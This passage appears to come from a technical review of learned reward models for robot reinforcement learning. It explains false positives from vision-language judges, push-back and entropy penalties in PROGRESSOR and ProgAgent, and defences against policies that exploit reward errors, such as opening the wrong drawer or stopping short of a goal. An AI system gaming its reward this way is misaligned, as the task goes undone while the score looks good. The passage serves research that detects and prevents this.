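False successes can also stop a policy from learning the task at all. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) used Qwen3-VL-8B to detect whether a simulated robot had put a nut on a peg. The model often classified the task as complete too early, for instance when the robot had only picked up the nut. In five training runs, the predicted reward rose but the policies never completed the task.

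To reduce false positives, Demo2Reward uses a few demonstrations to rewrite the instruction given to the model. A second model proposes a more precise description, and the method keeps it if it reduces mistakes on clips from the demonstrations. False positives count 100 times as much as missed successes. On a task that involved moving a can, the false-positive rate fell from 26.1% to zero, but the share of true successes that the model recognized also fell, from 100% to 68.8%. These figures are for the clips used to choose the wording, so the model may make more errors on new attempts.

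The stricter judgments still produced better policies. On a real robot that put a lid on a pot, the success rate after about 100 attempts was 20 percentage points higher than with the original instruction and about the same as with a hand-written success test. These experiments used a yes-or-no reward at the end of each attempt, so they don't show whether the method would work for progress scores.

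It may be worth missing some successes to avoid rewarding failures. In experiments on a video game, *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) found that rewarding an agent for instructions it had not followed slowed learning more than giving no rewards for following instructions. *VLAW* (2026) counts an attempt as a success only if the model gives "yes" a probability above 80%. On 40 attempts that people had labelled, this gave far fewer false positives than asking the model for a direct yes or no.

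### Lowering the score during practice

All of these remedies fix the reward model before the policy trains. In *PROGRESSOR*, Ayalew, Zhang and colleagues keep changing it during practice. Their network receives three frames from a demonstration, i, j and g, and predicts how far frame j is along the way from i to g. The training label is

δ = (j − i)/(g − i)

The network predicts a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The target distribution has mean δ and a standard deviation of 1/(g − i), or a fixed minimum if that is larger. Training reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two. When the robot practises, the reward for the current image, given the starting image and a goal image, is

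R = μ − 0.4H

where H is the entropy of the predicted distribution, which equals log σ plus a constant. Doubling σ lowers the reward by about 0.28, more than a quarter of the whole progress scale. The robot therefore earns less in states where the prediction is uncertain. This doesn't help when the network is confident and wrong, and a single normal distribution can't represent two separate possibilities for a scene that recurs.

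The other defence is called push-back. During practice, the researchers regularly retrain the network on demonstrations with their usual labels and on recent rollouts with a target mean of 0.9μ. Each update moves the score of each rollout state towards 90% of its current value. If the network learned each target exactly, a mistaken score of 0.8 would fall to 0.72, then 0.65, and to 0.28 after ten rounds. Training on the demonstrations counteracts this fall for the states they contain.

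Ayalew and colleagues tested the method on six Meta-World tasks, with 100 demonstrations per task and five training runs. It did better than Rank2Reward and the other methods on most tasks. Push-back made the clearest difference on opening a door and hammering. Without it, the method still did better than all the others on opening a drawer and reaching, so push-back isn't always necessary. In the real-robot experiments, they used the score only to weight recorded demonstrations, so they didn't test push-back there.

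### When the policy's states are good

Push-back lowers the score of every state in the rollouts, even if the policy is doing the task perfectly. If a state also appears in the demonstrations, the two training targets pull in opposite directions. Let w be the number of times the state appears in the rollout samples for each time it appears in the demonstration samples. Setting the two pulls to cancel gives

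(μ − δ) + w(μ − 0.9μ) = 0

so the score settles at μ = δ/(1 + 0.1w).

When w is 1, the state keeps 91% of its correct score, whereas the goal-proximity method of Lee, Szot and colleagues halves the score in the same situation. But the score falls further if the policy visits a state more often than the demonstrators did. Suppose a robot reaches its target early and stays there, so w is 10 for the finished state. The score of that state falls from 1 to 0.5, while a state 60% of the way through, with w equal to 1, falls only from 0.6 to 0.55, so the robot can get a higher score by stopping short of the target.

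A similar effect may explain the results on the reaching task. Success peaked after a tenth of the training steps, and then the return declined, more steeply with push-back than without it. Ayalew and colleagues suspect that push-back had begun to penalize behaviour close to the expert's, and they suggest varying the factor of 0.9 during training.

*ProgAgent* (Tan, Adineera and Kim, 2026) uses the same kind of three-image network but pushes the scores of rollouts towards a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a large spread. States that appear only in rollouts should therefore get a low, uncertain score. Because the target spread is large, the mean is pulled only weakly towards 0, so states that also appear in the demonstrations can keep most of their score.

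ProgAgent learned three simulated tasks in sequence and succeeded in 98.8%, 73.5% and 72.6% of attempts, compared with 43.1%, 54.8% and 61.7% for Rank2Reward. But ProgAgent also had methods for remembering earlier tasks, so the gap doesn't measure the benefit of its reward. In a more relevant test, ProgAgent without push-back succeeded less often at the last task, closing a window.

The evidence for ProgAgent is thin. The paper describes score curves for successful and failed attempts as the "expected outcome", and its abstract mentions real-robot trials that don't appear among the experiments. It also claims that its potential-based reward leaves the best policy unchanged. That guarantee requires a separate task reward, but ProgAgent trains only on the shaping reward.

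### What the defences cost

| Defence | What it needs | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Training on simulated failures (SOLE-R1) | A simulator that can produce failures and measure progress | Reward for some near misses |
| A discriminator (Rank2Reward) | Demonstrations of the task and retraining during practice | Reward for useful states that no demonstrator visited |
| Push-back (PROGRESSOR, ProgAgent) | Demonstrations of the task and retraining during practice | Part of the score for good states |
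| Stricter success judgments (Demo2Reward, VLAW) | A few demonstrations, or a higher threshold | Recognition of some real successes |
| Resetting other objects before scoring (CriticHack) | Training in a simulator | Protection against errors that don't involve other objects |
| A separate success signal (Event2Reward) | A reliable way to judge every attempt | Practice without outside supervision |

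A discriminator or push-back might help when an agent opens the wrong drawer, because the demonstrations would show only the middle drawer opening. But both methods need demonstrations of the task, which general-purpose reward models are supposed to make unnecessary. SOLE-R1 needs no demonstrations for a new task, but its conservative scores can leave a policy with too little reward to learn from.

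To correct the final score, Luo and colleagues put every object that the instruction doesn't mention back where it started after each simulated attempt, then render the video again and score it with Robometer. Opening the upper drawer then adds nothing to the score, because the new video shows that drawer in its original position. With this reward, success rose by 14.1 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9, almost the same as with the true reward. The policies also worked on the real arm, where they opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials. A simpler rule, which gave no reward if another object moved, failed because successful attempts often nudged the other drawers.

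Training more gently didn't solve the problem. With Robometer's reward, wrong-drawer failures increased at every checkpoint as the policy moved further from its starting point, so a stronger penalty for moving away from it would only slow the increase.

An accurate, separate success signal offers the strongest protection, because potential-based shaping, which Nie and colleagues use in Event2Reward, then can't change which policy is best. If another camera-based model supplies the success signal, its mistakes can cause the same problem, as those of Robometer's success detector did with the drawers.

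Luo and colleagues propose a check for people who can't judge every attempt. Before training, they run the starting policy 120 to 512 times and have a simulator or a person label the outcomes. They reject the reward if wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts those failures could replace. The check was correct in all nine of their studies, and they made seven of the predictions before training. A single training run uses 5,040 attempts, so labelling the initial sample takes far less work than labelling them all, but the check can't detect failures that emerge only later in training.
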